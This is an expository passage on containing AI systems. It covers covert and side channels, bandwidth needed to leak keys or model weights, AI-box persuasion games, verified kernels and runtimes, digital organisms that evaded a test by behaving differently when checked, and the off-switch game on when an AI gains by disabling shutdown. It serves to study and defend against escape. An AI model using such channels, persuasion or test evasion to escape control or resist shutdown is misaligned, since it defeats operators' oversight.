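A program can leak information through the bill for its use because the program's owner gets a copy. If the program can choose the last two digits of the amount, it has 100 options, so each bill can carry log₂ 100, or about 6.6, bits. It could send a 256-bit key, the kind of secret number that protects encrypted files, in 39 bills.

A program can leak data through a file that it has permission only to read. Some systems stop a program from writing to a file while another is reading it. The confined program opens the file to signal a 1 and closes it to signal a 0. Its owner's program tries to open the same file for writing, and a refusal means 1. The two programs use two more files in the same way to signal when each bit is ready and when it has arrived. Lampson's remedy is to let the confined program continue reading from a copy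 when another program wants to write, so that the writer is never refused.

Lampson proposed that a confined program should call only programs that are also confined or are trusted not to leak. Forbidding all calls to other programs would be the simplest rule, but he thought it "quite impractical", since the program then couldn't even ask the kernel for a file. The kernel has to be trusted, so its designers must find and block every channel that runs through it. Lampson doubted that any rigorous method could find them all in a system of even moderate complexity.

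Lampson proposed that the customer decide what goes into both legitimate and covert channels. The customer sets the bill, a legitimate channel, in advance, and the program's owner can refuse the job at that price. To control a covert channel, the kernel makes the program's load on the computer match a pattern the customer has chosen, by slowing the program down or adding pointless disk accesses. This can use a lot of computing resources, so for customers who can accept some leakage, Lampson suggested limiting how fast a covert channel can carry information.

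He also required that a confined program keep no data from one run to the next, because it could store a customer's data and hand it over when the program's owner next ran it. An AI agent that keeps notes between jobs for different users breaks this rule unless the operator keeps each user's notes separate.

### Timing, shared caches and power

A side channel leaks information that a program was not designed to send. Suppose a program checks a password letter by letter and stops at the first wrong letter. A guess with the right first letter takes slightly longer to fail, so an attacker who can measure the difference can work out the password one letter at a time. For a password of eight lower-case letters, this takes at most 26 × 8 = 208 guesses instead of up to 209 billion.

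Programs can leak information through the processor's cache, a small, fast memory for recently used data that several programs often share. A spying program can fill the cache with its own data, wait, and then time how long the data takes to read back. Slow reads reveal which parts of the cache another program has used in the meantime. If that program looks up different data for different digits of a secret key, the pattern reveals part of the key. Power use can also reveal a key, because a processor draws slightly different amounts of electricity for different operations.

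A program can also use these effects on purpose, for instance by computing heavily to signal a 1 and idling to signal a 0. Shmatikov's lecture slides, *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security*, list system load, file locks and power consumption as covert channels.

Engineers can close a particular leak once they know about it. The password check can always compare all eight letters, and the kernel can give two programs separate parts of the cache. But programs share hardware because sharing makes computers faster and cheaper, and whenever one program can slow another, the delay carries information. Steven Lipner concluded in 1975 that system designers could close storage and legitimate channels with little loss of efficiency, but closing covert channels seemed to slow the system unreasonably. In principle, each program could have a clock that advances only with its own activity, so it couldn't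 notice delays caused by others, but a user could still measure those delays with a watch.

### How much a slow channel can carry

Making a channel noisy slows a leak without stopping it. Lampson noted that a program can send information reliably through its effect on the system, however small the effect, as long as it isn't zero. Suppose each signal is a 0 or a 1 and arrives wrong with probability *e*. The channel's capacity, the highest rate at which any code can send information reliably, is then

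*C* = 1 + *e* log₂ *e* + (1 − *e*) log₂(1 − *e*) bits per signal.

If 45% of signals arrive wrong, which is close to pure guessing, *C* is about 0.0072 bits per signal. At 100 signals a second, a 256-bit key can still leak in about six minutes. If the operator adds noise until 49% arrive wrong, leaking the key takes about two and a half hours.

The size of the secret matters as much as the speed of the channel. The table includes the Slammer worm and the weights of two models from earlier examples.

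| Information | Size | At 1 bit a second | At 1,000 bits a second | At 1 million bits a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256-bit key | 256 bits | 4 minutes | 0.3 seconds | Less than a millisecond |
| Slammer worm | 376 bytes | 50 minutes | 3 seconds | 3 milliseconds |
| Small model's weights | 4.5 GB | 1,100 years | 14 months | 10 hours |
| Larger model's weights | 140 GB | 35,000 years | 35 years | 13 days |

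A limit on output therefore strongly protects a large model's weights. If the limit covers every channel, nothing inside can get around it, however capable it is, which is true of very few safeguards. Rounding the larger model's parameters to 4 bits would cut the time needed to send them out from 35,000 years to about 9,000, which is still long enough to protect them.

The limit is harder to apply to a model that serves the public, because its ordinary answers can carry out a lot of data. An answer of 500 tokens is about 2 kB of text, so 70 million answers could hold 140 GB. One account that received 1,000 answers a day would need about 190 years to collect them all, but 10,000 accounts working together would need a week. An operator therefore has to monitor the total as well as each account. In practice the leak would take much longer, because answers made up entirely of weights would look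 like gibberish and someone would report them. The model would also need access to its weights file, which it doesn't normally have while it runs.

An output limit does almost nothing to protect small secrets. A 256-bit key takes 64 characters in hexadecimal, so any limit that allows one sentence also allows the key. The remedy is to keep keys and passwords out of the sandbox.

Limiting how much a program can output does not make its answers harmless. If engineers ask whether a bridge design is safe and the program wrongly answers yes, that one-bit answer may lead to deaths. Unlike sending a key, which requires a receiver who knows the code, a misleading answer can do harm whenever a reader believes it.

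### Oracles and their readers

In writing on AI safety, an oracle is a system that acts only by answering questions. *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, reviewed ways of controlling an oracle and concluded that it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous. Stuart Russell favours oracles with restricted answers if superintelligence is near, but points out that an oracle would still have a reason to escape, because outside it could get more computing power and perhaps control which questions people ask it.

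A confined program might not need a software flaw to escape, because its answers go to people who can open the sandbox. The computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge argued in 1993 that confinement is impractical for this reason. He imagined being locked in a house by masters who thought a million times more slowly than he did, and had little doubt that within some years of his own time he could think of "helpful advice" that would also set him free. At that ratio, one day for the masters is about 2,700 years for the prisoner. The argument assumes an enormous advantage in speed, and masters who follow advice without understanding what it does.

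### The AI-box games

People who proposed keeping an AI in a sealed computer often said that they would refuse to let it out. In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, tested this claim on two of them in text conversations, playing the AI while the other person played a gatekeeper. Both gatekeepers let the AI out, even though Yudkowsky would have paid the first $10 and the second $20 for keeping it in.

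The two sides had agreed in advance only to talk for at least two hours and to keep what they said secret. Yudkowsky wrote fuller rules afterwards, which a later player summarised in *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*. The rules forbid the AI player to offer real bribes or make real threats, and they require the gatekeeper to keep talking for the full two hours. A release counts only if the gatekeeper grants it knowingly and voluntarily.

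If the players reported them honestly, the games show that some people can be talked into releasing the AI, but not how often this would happen. Even if the two gatekeepers had been a random sample, two releases out of two would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate as low as 22%. They were volunteers in a game, and opening a real sandbox could cost an operator much more than $20. The secrecy also prevents anyone from checking which arguments worked. Later gatekeepers who won seem to have been more willing to publish their transcripts than those who lost, so the public record probably overrepresents their wins. However, the games may understate the risk from a more persuasive AI, because a human played the AI.

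### Experiments on AI persuasion

Much better evidence now exists on whether AI systems can change people's minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a preprint first posted in June, reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. AISI funded the work and employs several of the researchers.

In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then chatted by text with either an AI system or a human persuader, for a median of 14 minutes, and rated the proposal again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The table shows the average shift towards the proposal compared with the control group.

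| Human persuaders | Number | Shift they achieved | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Returning debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

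The debaters had chosen the topics, been paid to research them and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The coaching let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. In the first two experiments, the best individual scored an estimated 9.9 points, compared with an average of 13.9 for the AI systems.

The most useful result for sandbox design is that limiting the length and speed of the AI's messages made it considerably less persuasive, though still about as persuasive as a coached debater. The AI normally wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers held it to similar lengths and speeds, the number of checkable factual claims it made fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than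 the number of accurate claims did.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average donation by 21 pence over the control group, and professional fundraisers raised it by 7 pence.

The effects mostly faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed participants in the first three experiments again five to ten months later, the AI's average effect on attitudes had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. In the donation experiment, they could no longer detect any effect after about four and a half months. This is only modestly reassuring for sandbox security, because a guard would need to stay persuaded only long enough to open the sandbox.

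None of these experiments tested whether an AI could persuade an operator to break a security rule. Moving someone a few points on a policy question, or getting a few pence out of a bonus, is far easier than getting a trained employee to risk their job. The participants were also online volunteers who didn't know whether they were talking to a machine. An operator would know, but Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. Knowing the subject protected participants only slightly, as the AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among better-informed participants and 7.0 among less-informed ones. The researchers had instructed the models to persuade, so the results don't show whether a model would try it unasked.

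### Restricting, reviewing and delaying answers

The narrowest defence is to restrict the form of the answers. A program that must choose one of 20 options sends at most 4.3 bits each time, which is too little to make an argument. This suits a program that sorts X-rays or picks a chess move. It is nearly useless for one that should explain a diagnosis or write a report, and people often need explanations to notice a wrong answer. A longer answer can be acceptable if other software is able to check it, as with a mathematical proof. But a theorem usually has many valid proofs, so the program can still hide a message in its choice of proof.

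Another option is to have several people approve each answer before anyone acts on it. If a misleading answer fools each of three reviewers independently one time in ten, it fools all three one time in a thousand. As with duplicate off switches, the real figure will be higher. If one misleading answer in fifty exploits an assumption that all the reviewers share, at least 2% of misleading answers will get through, however many reviewers there are. Adding reviewers also means rejecting more good work. If each wrongly rejects 5% of sound answers independently, three together reject 14%, and the checking takes three times as much staff time. It probably helps more to make sure that nobody who talks to the program can open the sandbox alone.

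Bostrom suggested asking several slightly different oracles the same question and showing people the answer only if they all agree. This works for questions with one short correct answer, but not for essays, since two honest systems will write different ones. Systems trained on much the same data may also agree on a wrong answer.

Operators can also delay the release of an answer. Conitzer considers the strictest form, in which people shut the AI down before reading what it has written. The AI then can't adjust its argument to a reader's doubts, as the AI systems in the persuasion experiments could. Conitzer doubts that this is enough, because the text might still be designed to trick readers into restarting the AI outside the sandbox. An AI that expects to be off before anyone reads its text seems to have little reason to write one like that, but it might suspect that somebody is reading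 early.

The delay matters little when the job is a long calculation or a search for errors in a fixed body of code. If the question was unclear, each correction requires another complete run. An agent that keeps a website working can't operate this way at all, because its repairs have to take effect while the agent is still running.

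## Proving in advance that a program will stay contained

The safeguards described so far apply while a program is running or after it has produced something. Operators might prefer to inspect a program first and run it only if they can prove it will stay within its limits. Alan Turing's 1936 work implies that no procedure can do this correctly for every program. The mathematics supports a much narrower claim than some researchers' conclusion that nobody can reliably contain a superintelligent AI.

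### The halting problem

Some programs finish and others run forever. The halting problem is to find one method that can work out, for any program and input, which will happen. Running the program doesn't settle it. Evans points out in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* that a program still running after a million steps may stop one step later.

Turing proved that no such method exists. A short version of the proof starts by supposing that somebody has written a perfect checker, called HALTS. We can then write a program called CONTRARY, which contains HALTS and works as follows:

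1. It runs HALTS on CONTRARY's own code.
2. If HALTS outputs "finishes", CONTRARY goes into an endless loop.
3. If HALTS outputs "runs forever", CONTRARY stops.

Both possible outputs are wrong, and a checker that never produces an output isn't perfect either, so HALTS can't exist. Adding a special rule for CONTRARY doesn't help, because the repaired checker is a new program, and somebody can write a new CONTRARY that contains it.

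The proof assumes unlimited memory, so it doesn't rule out a perfect check for a program with a memory limit and no outside input. Such a check is possible, but it is usually far too slow.

### Rice's theorem

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended Turing's result to almost every question about what programs do. If some programs behave in a certain way and others don't, no method can tell correctly, for every program, whether it behaves that way. Computer scientists call such questions undecidable. Rice's theorem doesn't apply to questions about a program's text, such as whether its file contains the word "delete", which is easy to check. It does apply to whether the program will ever delete anything.

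No checker can always tell whether a program will ever send an email. If one could, we could use it to find out whether any program *P* finishes, by checking a new program that runs *P* and then sends an email. The new program would send its email only if *P* finished, so the checker would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

This argument has a small gap, because *P* might send an email of its own and then run forever. We can close the gap by redirecting *P*'s emails to a dummy mailbox. Evans makes the same repair in his version of the proof, which is about viruses, by redirecting everything *P* writes to temporary copies of files.

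The argument also works if we replace "sends an email" with "copies itself" or "contacts another computer". No perfect advance check exists for most of the things an operator would want to know.

### Cohen's result about viruses

Fred Cohen, one of the first researchers to study computer viruses, defined a virus as a program that infects other programs by inserting a possibly altered copy of itself. In *Cure of Computer Viruses*, Cohen (1984) used an argument like Turing's to show that no detector can recognise every virus without error. He described a program that runs the detector on its own code and infects other programs only if the detector outputs "not a virus", so the detector is wrong about this program whatever it outputs.

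Cohen also showed that no method can always tell whether two altered copies of a virus are equivalent. A virus can exploit this by adding random, harmless instructions to each new copy. Watching what programs do doesn't fully solve the problem either, because legitimate programs may do the same things as viruses. For example, a compiler, which turns a programmer's code into a form the computer can run, meets Cohen's definition of a virus when it compiles a new version of itself.

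A scanner can still catch any particular virus. Cohen's example virus marks the first line of each infected file with the number 1234567, so a scanner only has to search for that number. The virus writer can then change the number to 123456 to escape the scanner. No scanner can be perfect. It could miss no viruses by flagging every file, or raise no false alarms by flagging none, but either way it would be useless. According to Evans, makers of commercial scanners look for a compromise between annoying their customers and missing too many real viruses.

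### The argument that containment is incomputable

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) applies this reasoning to AI. It describes a hypothetical checker, Harm(*R*, *D*), that determines whether running a program *R* on input *D* will harm people. The input may describe the state of the whole world. A second program, Control(*R*, *D*), blocks *R* if the answer is yes and otherwise lets it run.

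Their proof that Harm can't exist has four steps.

1. Take any program *T* and input *I*.
2. Build a program, HaltHarm, that runs *T* on *I* and then carries out an action that harms people.
3. HaltHarm harms people only if *T* finishes.
4. A perfect harm-checker could therefore solve the halting problem, so no such checker exists.

Alfonseca and colleagues then assume that a superintelligent machine could run any program, including HaltHarm. They conclude that the containment problem is incomputable, meaning that no single procedure solves every case.

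The proof by Alfonseca and colleagues is sound, but its conclusion depends on an unusual definition. They call a machine containable only if some strategy stops it from acting when there is reason to predict harm and lets it act *in every other case*. By this definition, an operator who never switches the machine on hasn't contained it, because leaving it off also blocks its harmless actions. The theorem doesn't rule out containment in the ordinary sense, which requires only that a program's effects stay within limits.

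The proof itself relies on a kind of containment. Step 3 works only if running *T* is harmless in itself, and Alfonseca and colleagues justify this by saying that a Turing machine (the idealised computer used in such proofs) is isolated from the outside world. An operator could isolate the whole of HaltHarm in the same way. If the harmful action needs a network connection, the operator can prevent it by running HaltHarm on a machine without one, and doesn't need to know whether *T* finishes.

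### Particular programs and arbitrary programs

Within weeks, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge published a reply, *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). It points out that Rice's theorem rules out a single method that works for every program, while engineers want to know about the particular program in front of them. Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement. Similarly, anyone can see that a program that prints one sentence and stops is harmless.

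Alfonseca and colleagues accept that engineers can verify restricted kinds of program, such as those used in train scheduling, but argue that a superintelligence would need to run arbitrary programs to help with epidemics, poverty or climate change. CSER replies that developers could design an AI not to run arbitrary programs, because the problems people want solved aren't arbitrary.

CSER's argument is stronger in principle, but today's agents write and run new code all the time, and removing this ability would make them much less useful. CSER also concedes that a complex program can be too hard to predict even when no theorem rules out predicting it.

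Work on "busy beavers" gives an idea of how hard it can be to prove whether a program will ever stop. A busy beaver is the Turing machine that, starting from a blank tape, writes the most symbols before stopping, among all machines with the same number of internal states. Alfonseca and colleagues wrote that about 40 five-state machines seemed to run forever, but nobody had proved it. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled all the remaining cases with a computer-checked proof, confirming that the long-standing champion, which stops after 47,176,870 steps, was the best. It had taken people decades to understand programs whose complete rules fit in a table with ten entries, and the six-state case is still open. Ordinary software is far larger but usually easier to reason about, because its programmers meant other people to understand it.

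Alfonseca and colleagues also concede that an imperfect checker could have a very small error rate, though never zero. That would be good enough for programs with accidental faults, but not for programs written by an attacker who can study the checker.

### Checkers that reject whatever they can't prove safe

A checker can avoid approving unsafe programs if it is allowed to reject some safe ones. It approves a program only when it finds a proof of safety and rejects all others, including programs it can't analyze. This is consistent with the results of Turing and Rice, who ruled out only checkers that are right about every program.

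The Linux kernel has contained a checker of this kind for more than a decade. A feature called eBPF lets people load small programs into the kernel, for example to filter network traffic or measure performance. These programs run with the kernel's privileges, so a mistake in one could crash the machine or expose its data. Before accepting a program, the eBPF verifier follows the possible paths through its instructions and works out the range of values each number could have. It rejects the program if any path might read memory outside the permitted area. It originally rejected all loops too. Since 2019 it has accepted loops that it can follow to the end, but it rejects a program if it has to examine more than a million instructions.

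Suppose a program has a table with 16 one-byte entries, numbered 0 to 15. It receives a number *x* between 0 and 15, calculates *y* = 15 − *x*, and reads entry *x* + *y*. This is safe because *x* + *y* is always 15. But the verifier keeps a separate range for each number and doesn't record that *y* depends on *x*, so it calculates that the sum could be as high as 30 and rejects the program. The programmer has to add a test that the sum is below 16, even though the test can never fail.

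The verifier is part of the trusted computing base and has more than 20,000 lines of code. In 2020 and 2021, security researchers found errors in how it calculated ranges. These errors allowed ordinary users to load a harmful program and gain administrator rights. Many versions of Linux now let only administrators load eBPF programs.

*Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms*, by Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, explains that a check made entirely before a program runs can enforce only decidable policies, those for which some method always reaches the right answer in a finite time. "This program will never read outside its memory" is not decidable. The Linux developers replaced it with a stricter, decidable policy, which requires the verifier's rules to show within a million instructions that the program won't read outside its memory. This policy also rejects some safe programs.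 It rejects few safe packet filters, which are short and simple, but it would reject much of the safe code that an AI agent writes to analyse a company's sales.

Another approach, *proof-carrying code*, requires a program's author to supply a proof that it follows the recipient's policy. The recipient's computer checks the proof before running the program. Checking a proof is usually far easier than finding one, and an invalid proof fails the check, so the recipient doesn't have to trust the author. This would suit code written by an AI. However, somebody still has to find the proof, and for many useful programs nobody can do so with a reasonable amount of effort.

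### Rules that a monitor can enforce

An operator who can't predict what a program will do can still check each step just before the program takes it. For example, a monitor that can recognise the harmful action in HaltHarm can end the program if it reaches that action, and otherwise doesn't need to intervene.

Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies*, a paper from 2000, worked out which rules a monitor of this kind could enforce. The monitor knows what the program has done so far and can end it, but has no information about what the program will do later or might have done in other circumstances. Schneider showed that an enforceable rule must meet three conditions:

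- It must be possible to judge each run of the program on its own, without comparing it with other runs.
- Once a run has broken the rule, nothing the program does later can put it right.
- Every violation must show up after a finite number of steps.

Rules that meet these conditions are called *safety properties*. In this technical sense, "safety" means that some specified bad thing never happens. The table applies the conditions to several rules.

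| Rule | Can a monitor enforce it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Open only the listed files | Yes | It can end the program just before the program opens any other file |
| Send no messages after reading a file | Yes | It only has to remember whether the program has read a file |
| Reveal nothing about a secret | Not exactly | The answer depends on what the program would have output if the secret had been different |
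| Give every user a turn eventually | No | However long a user has waited, the turn could still come |
| Never make a user wait more than ten seconds | No | Ending the program doesn't stop the clock |

The last rule meets all three conditions, but a monitor can't enforce it. Schneider notes that a monitor could enforce a limit counted in program steps instead of seconds, because a program that has ended takes no more steps. Basin et al. (2012) later refined his account by separating the actions a monitor can stop from those it can only observe. Hamlen, Schneider and colleagues found other rules that meet his conditions but that no monitor can enforce.

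Solving Lampson's confinement problem requires the rule about secrets. Operators can approximate it with a stricter rule, such as forbidding a program to send messages after it reads a file. This stops leaks through messages, but it also blocks a message that says only "finished". As with the eBPF verifier, a machine can enforce the stricter rule, but some harmless behaviour is forbidden too.

The monitor also has to check every relevant step and be out of the program's reach, as Anderson required. Schneider warns that checking every step can be hard, since a program may have many ways to send a message, some of them obscure. A rule against sending messages would have missed the message board that OpenAI's agents set up in a shared package service, unless the rule's author had counted using that service as sending.

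The larger difficulty is that harm is a consequence of a program's steps, not a step that a monitor can recognise. A monitor can recognise when a program opens a file or makes a connection, but not when an engineer believes the program's wrong answer about a bridge. Before a monitor can block the harm in Alfonseca and colleagues' proof, somebody has to translate it into a list of forbidden actions, and the list will always leave some harms out.

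### Proving that the container works

Engineers normally verify a program against a specification, an exact description of what it should do, but AI models don't have one. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) note in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that developers train these models instead of designing them line by line, and discover only afterwards what they can do. The container around a model is ordinary software, though, so engineers can write a specification for it and try to prove that it works whatever the model does.

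The best-known verified container is seL4, a small kernel that keeps programs apart and controls how they communicate. In 2009 a team at the Australian research centre NICTA completed a proof that seL4's code, about 8,700 lines of C, does exactly what its specification requires. A computer checked every step of the proof. Later proofs showed that, under this specification, a program can't change data it has no permission to change and, in suitable configurations, can't learn data it has no permission to read. The proofs make no assumptions about what the program does, so they hold however clever or hostile it is.

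The original proof took about 20 person-years, including work on tools that other projects could reuse. At the same rate, a million lines of code would take about 2,300 person-years, so Anderson's condition about size still matters.

The proofs also depend on assumptions, which matter more as the program inside becomes more capable.

- **The hardware works as described.** In some memory chips, reading the same row of cells many times in quick succession can change bits in the neighbouring rows. A program could use this effect, known as Rowhammer, to alter memory that the kernel correctly forbids it to touch.
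- **Attached devices behave.** A network card or disk controller may be able to write to memory directly, without going through the kernel, so the operator has to trust it or use hardware that restricts it.
- **Timing doesn't matter.** The proof about reading data covers what programs store and send, but not how long they take, so it doesn't exclude leaks through a shared processor cache.
- **The permissions are right.** If an operator gives a sandboxed program access to a service that is connected to the internet, seL4 will correctly allow the program to use it.

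A verified kernel would prevent flaws like Copy Fail in the code that the proofs cover, but it would not have closed the internet connection that Anthropic left open by mistake.

### A proof about an agent's runtime

Moon and Varshney verified a different part of the container, the runtime that turns a model's output into actions. They treated the model as a source of arbitrary requests, so their proof needed no assumptions about the model's training, goals or intelligence. It had to show that, for every possible sequence of requests, the runtime carries out only those that a fixed policy allows.

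The method was tested on PocketFlow, a deliberately tiny open-source runtime that accepts four kinds of request. The policy lets the agent read files only inside a chosen folder, use only listed tools, and take a limited number of steps. If the model requests a file outside the folder, the runtime must reject the request.

The proof compares two descriptions of the runtime. One is simple, which makes the policy easy to prove for it, and the other is detailed and close to the real code. The proof shows that the two versions start in matching states, and that whenever the detailed version takes a step, the simple version can take one that leaves them in matching states again. By induction, they match after any number of steps. Since no sequence of requests can make the simple version break the policy, none can make the detailed version break it.

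AI models wrote most of the formal descriptions and proofs, and a separate program called Dafny checked them. Across four trial runs, checking each path through the runtime took between 1.2 and 2.5 seconds. Such proofs could therefore take much less work than the one for seL4, though PocketFlow is also a far smaller program. Moon and Varshney have not yet tried the method on larger runtimes such as LangChain.

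A model that writes both a specification and its proof could make the proof easy by specifying whatever the code already does. To prevent this, Moon and Varshney hid the code from the model while it wrote the safety policy. They also damaged each proof to confirm that Dafny would then reject it. In one comparison, however, they let the model see the code of an agent that didn't fit their standard template, and the model left one of the template's records empty. A statement such as "every file in this record is inside the folder" is true of an empty record, so the proof still passed every test. Someone told only that the agent was "verified" would not know that part of its behaviour had gone unchecked.

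The guarantee also applies only if every effect the agent can have on the outside world passes through the verified interface. Moon and Varshney list what lies outside it, including direct calls to other code, network access that doesn't go through the runtime, flaws in the kernel, and hardware faults. The proof doesn't cover timing or side channels, and nobody has formally proved that the final Python program matches the detailed description in these respects. The method also can't establish whether an answer is truthful or manipulative. Moon and Varshney therefore recommend running the verified runtime inside an ordinary sandbox.

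If the proof and its assumptions hold, even a more capable AI can't defeat a verified container through the interface. But it may well be better at finding flaws in everything the proof leaves out, so the probability that the whole system fails can still rise with the AI's ability.

The strength of the guarantee also depends on how narrow the permitted actions are. If one of them is "run any command on this computer", the agent can do almost anything while using only permitted actions, which is all the proof guarantees. Most agents that write software rely on such an action. To benefit from the proof, their operators would have to replace it with narrower ones, such as editing a file in the project or running its tests in a sandbox without a network connection, and accept that the agent will sometimes be unable to finish a job.

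## Programs that can anticipate being switched off

A proof about a container remains valid no matter what the program inside does, but most off switches have no such proof. A program that can affect the switch, or the people who use it, may make the switch useless before anyone needs it. This can happen even if the program has no goals and no idea that the switch exists.

### Organisms that played dead

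*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes from researchers who evolve programs, describes an experiment by the computer scientist Charles Ofria. His digital organisms were small programs that copied themselves, with occasional random mutations. Those that performed certain tasks ran faster and so made copies faster. Ofria was studying how organisms cope with harmful mutations, so he tried to keep their copying rates from improving. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system paused, measured the mutant's copying rate in an isolated test environment, and deleted the mutant if it copied itself faster than its parent.

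The organisms' copying rates stayed constant for a while and then began to rise. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved code that stopped them from copying themselves when they received those inputs. They passed the test because they appeared not to copy themselves, then copied themselves quickly outside it.

Ofria changed the test so that its inputs varied randomly, as they did in the main environment. This helped, but organisms then evolved to perform the tasks only some of the time. One that performed a task half the time had a 50% chance of not performing it during the test and so passing, and could then use the task to copy itself faster. Even if the test had been repeated ten times independently, an organism that performed the task one time in ten would have passed every test 35% of the time. Ofria eventually solved the problem by tracking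 copying rates along each line of descent and removing any organism that would have copied itself faster than its ancestors.

The test deleted the mutants that copied quickly during testing and spared those that copied quickly only at other times. Nothing in the organisms represented the test or a wish to survive it. Any automatic search can find ways around a safeguard in the same way. In another anecdote, researchers limited the processor time of programs evolved by GenProg, a tool for repairing faulty software. GenProg produced programs that slept forever, which used no processor time.

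Training an AI model is also a search, because it adjusts the weights towards behaviour that scores well. If training rewards good behaviour only under test conditions that the model can recognise, the model may learn to behave well only under those conditions.

### Why staying on serves most goals

A program that can plan doesn't need generations of trial and error to find a way around its off switch. Staying on helps it achieve almost any goal, as with Russell's coffee-fetching machine. Stephen Omohundro made this argument in 2008, and *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) contrasts it with the view that a machine will resist being switched off only if somebody programs it to value its own survival.

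How strong this incentive is depends on the task. Suppose that finishing is worth *V* to the program and that it will be switched off first with probability *g*. If it can reduce that probability to *f* by interfering with the switch, at a cost *c*, it does better by interfering when

(*g* − *f*)*V* > *c*.

If fetching coffee is worth 100 and the chance of being switched off on the way is one in 10,000, removing that chance is worth only 0.01. A few seconds' delay might lose more than that. If a six-month project is also worth 100 and has a 50% chance of being stopped, removing that chance is worth 50. The argument that a program would gain by preventing shutdown is therefore weak for short tasks that people rarely interrupt and much stronger for long ones.

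The argument also assumes that the program chooses actions by their expected results, can foresee being switched off, and has some means of preventing it. A sandbox is supposed to remove those means. The philosopher Elliott Thornley argues in *The shutdown problem* that making sure agents never have them would be difficult and would make agents less useful, since it would mean denying them web access, text channels and robot limbs. He therefore looks for motives that would make an agent accept shutdown.

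The term *c* covers every reason the program's goals give it not to interfere with its off switch, including any weight they give to people's wishes. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, points out that a program may have many goals, and that what helps with one can conflict with the others. He adds that a catastrophe would frustrate many goals. To conclude that AI systems would resist shutdown while causing a catastrophe, one has to assume that they care little about human welfare or that other goals outweigh it. This is a fair criticism of the argument when it is used to predict human extinction. But operators also worry about smaller harms, and an off switch has failed if a program can resist being stopped while it deletes a database.

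*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023), by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, gives a mathematical argument that a trained program can be likely to avoid shutdown in a situation unlike any in its training. The argument assumes that training is equally likely to have produced any set of values that fits the training situations. Any set that makes shutdown the best choice can be changed by swapping the value of being shut down with the value of another state that the program could keep returning to. A sufficiently patient program with the new values would avoid shutdown. If there are nine such states, each set of values that favours shutdown has nine counterparts that don't, so the probability that the program chooses shutdown is at most one in ten.

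The theorem's weak point is its assumption that every set of values is equally likely. Thorstad objects that current models learn general concepts and apply them to new cases, so a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake probably won't steal an albino one. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) criticises an earlier theorem of this type on similar grounds. Knowing what an agent would do under most rearrangements of its values tells us little about what it will do with the values it has. The theorem is best read as a warning about situations in which training provides no guidance.

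### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied when a program would do better by leaving its off switch alone. In their model, the program tries to maximise value for a human overseer but is uncertain what the overseer values. It is considering one action and can take it immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the overseer either allows the action or switches the program off.

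Suppose the program assigns a probability of 0.6 to the action being worth +10 to the overseer and 0.4 to its being worth −10. The overseer knows which is true.

- Acting immediately is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.
- Switching itself off is worth 0.
- Deferring to an overseer who never makes mistakes is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because the overseer blocks the action whenever it would be bad.

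The program does best by deferring because the overseer's decision gives it information that it lacks, so it needs no separate rule about obedience. If the switch were operated at random, a press would carry no information, and deferring would never be better than the best alternative.

Now suppose the overseer makes the wrong decision with probability ε. The overseer allows a good action with probability 1 − ε and a bad one with probability ε, so deferring is worth

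0.6 × 10 × (1 − ε) − 0.4 × 10 × ε = 6 − 10ε.

This is better than acting only if ε is below 0.4. The limit falls as the program becomes more confident.

| Probability that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a perfect overseer | Deferring is better if the overseer's error rate is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 10% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |
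| 100% | 10 | 10 | No such rate |

With these payoffs, the program gains by deferring only if the overseer is wrong less often than the program expects to be. A program that is certain it is right gains nothing by deferring, and if the overseer ever makes mistakes, it does better by disabling the switch. Overconfidence is therefore dangerous. A program that is right 60% of the time but estimates 99% would overrule an overseer who is wrong only 5% of the time.

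The limit is much less strict when a mistake could do great harm. Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.99 and −500 with probability 0.01. Acting is then worth 4.9, and deferring to an overseer with error rate ε is worth 9.9 − 14.9ε, so the program should defer if the overseer is wrong less than about a third of the time.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assumed more realistically that the overseer errs mainly when little is at stake. If the program's estimate of the action's value follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², deferring gains

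Δ = σ²*k* − |μ|*q*

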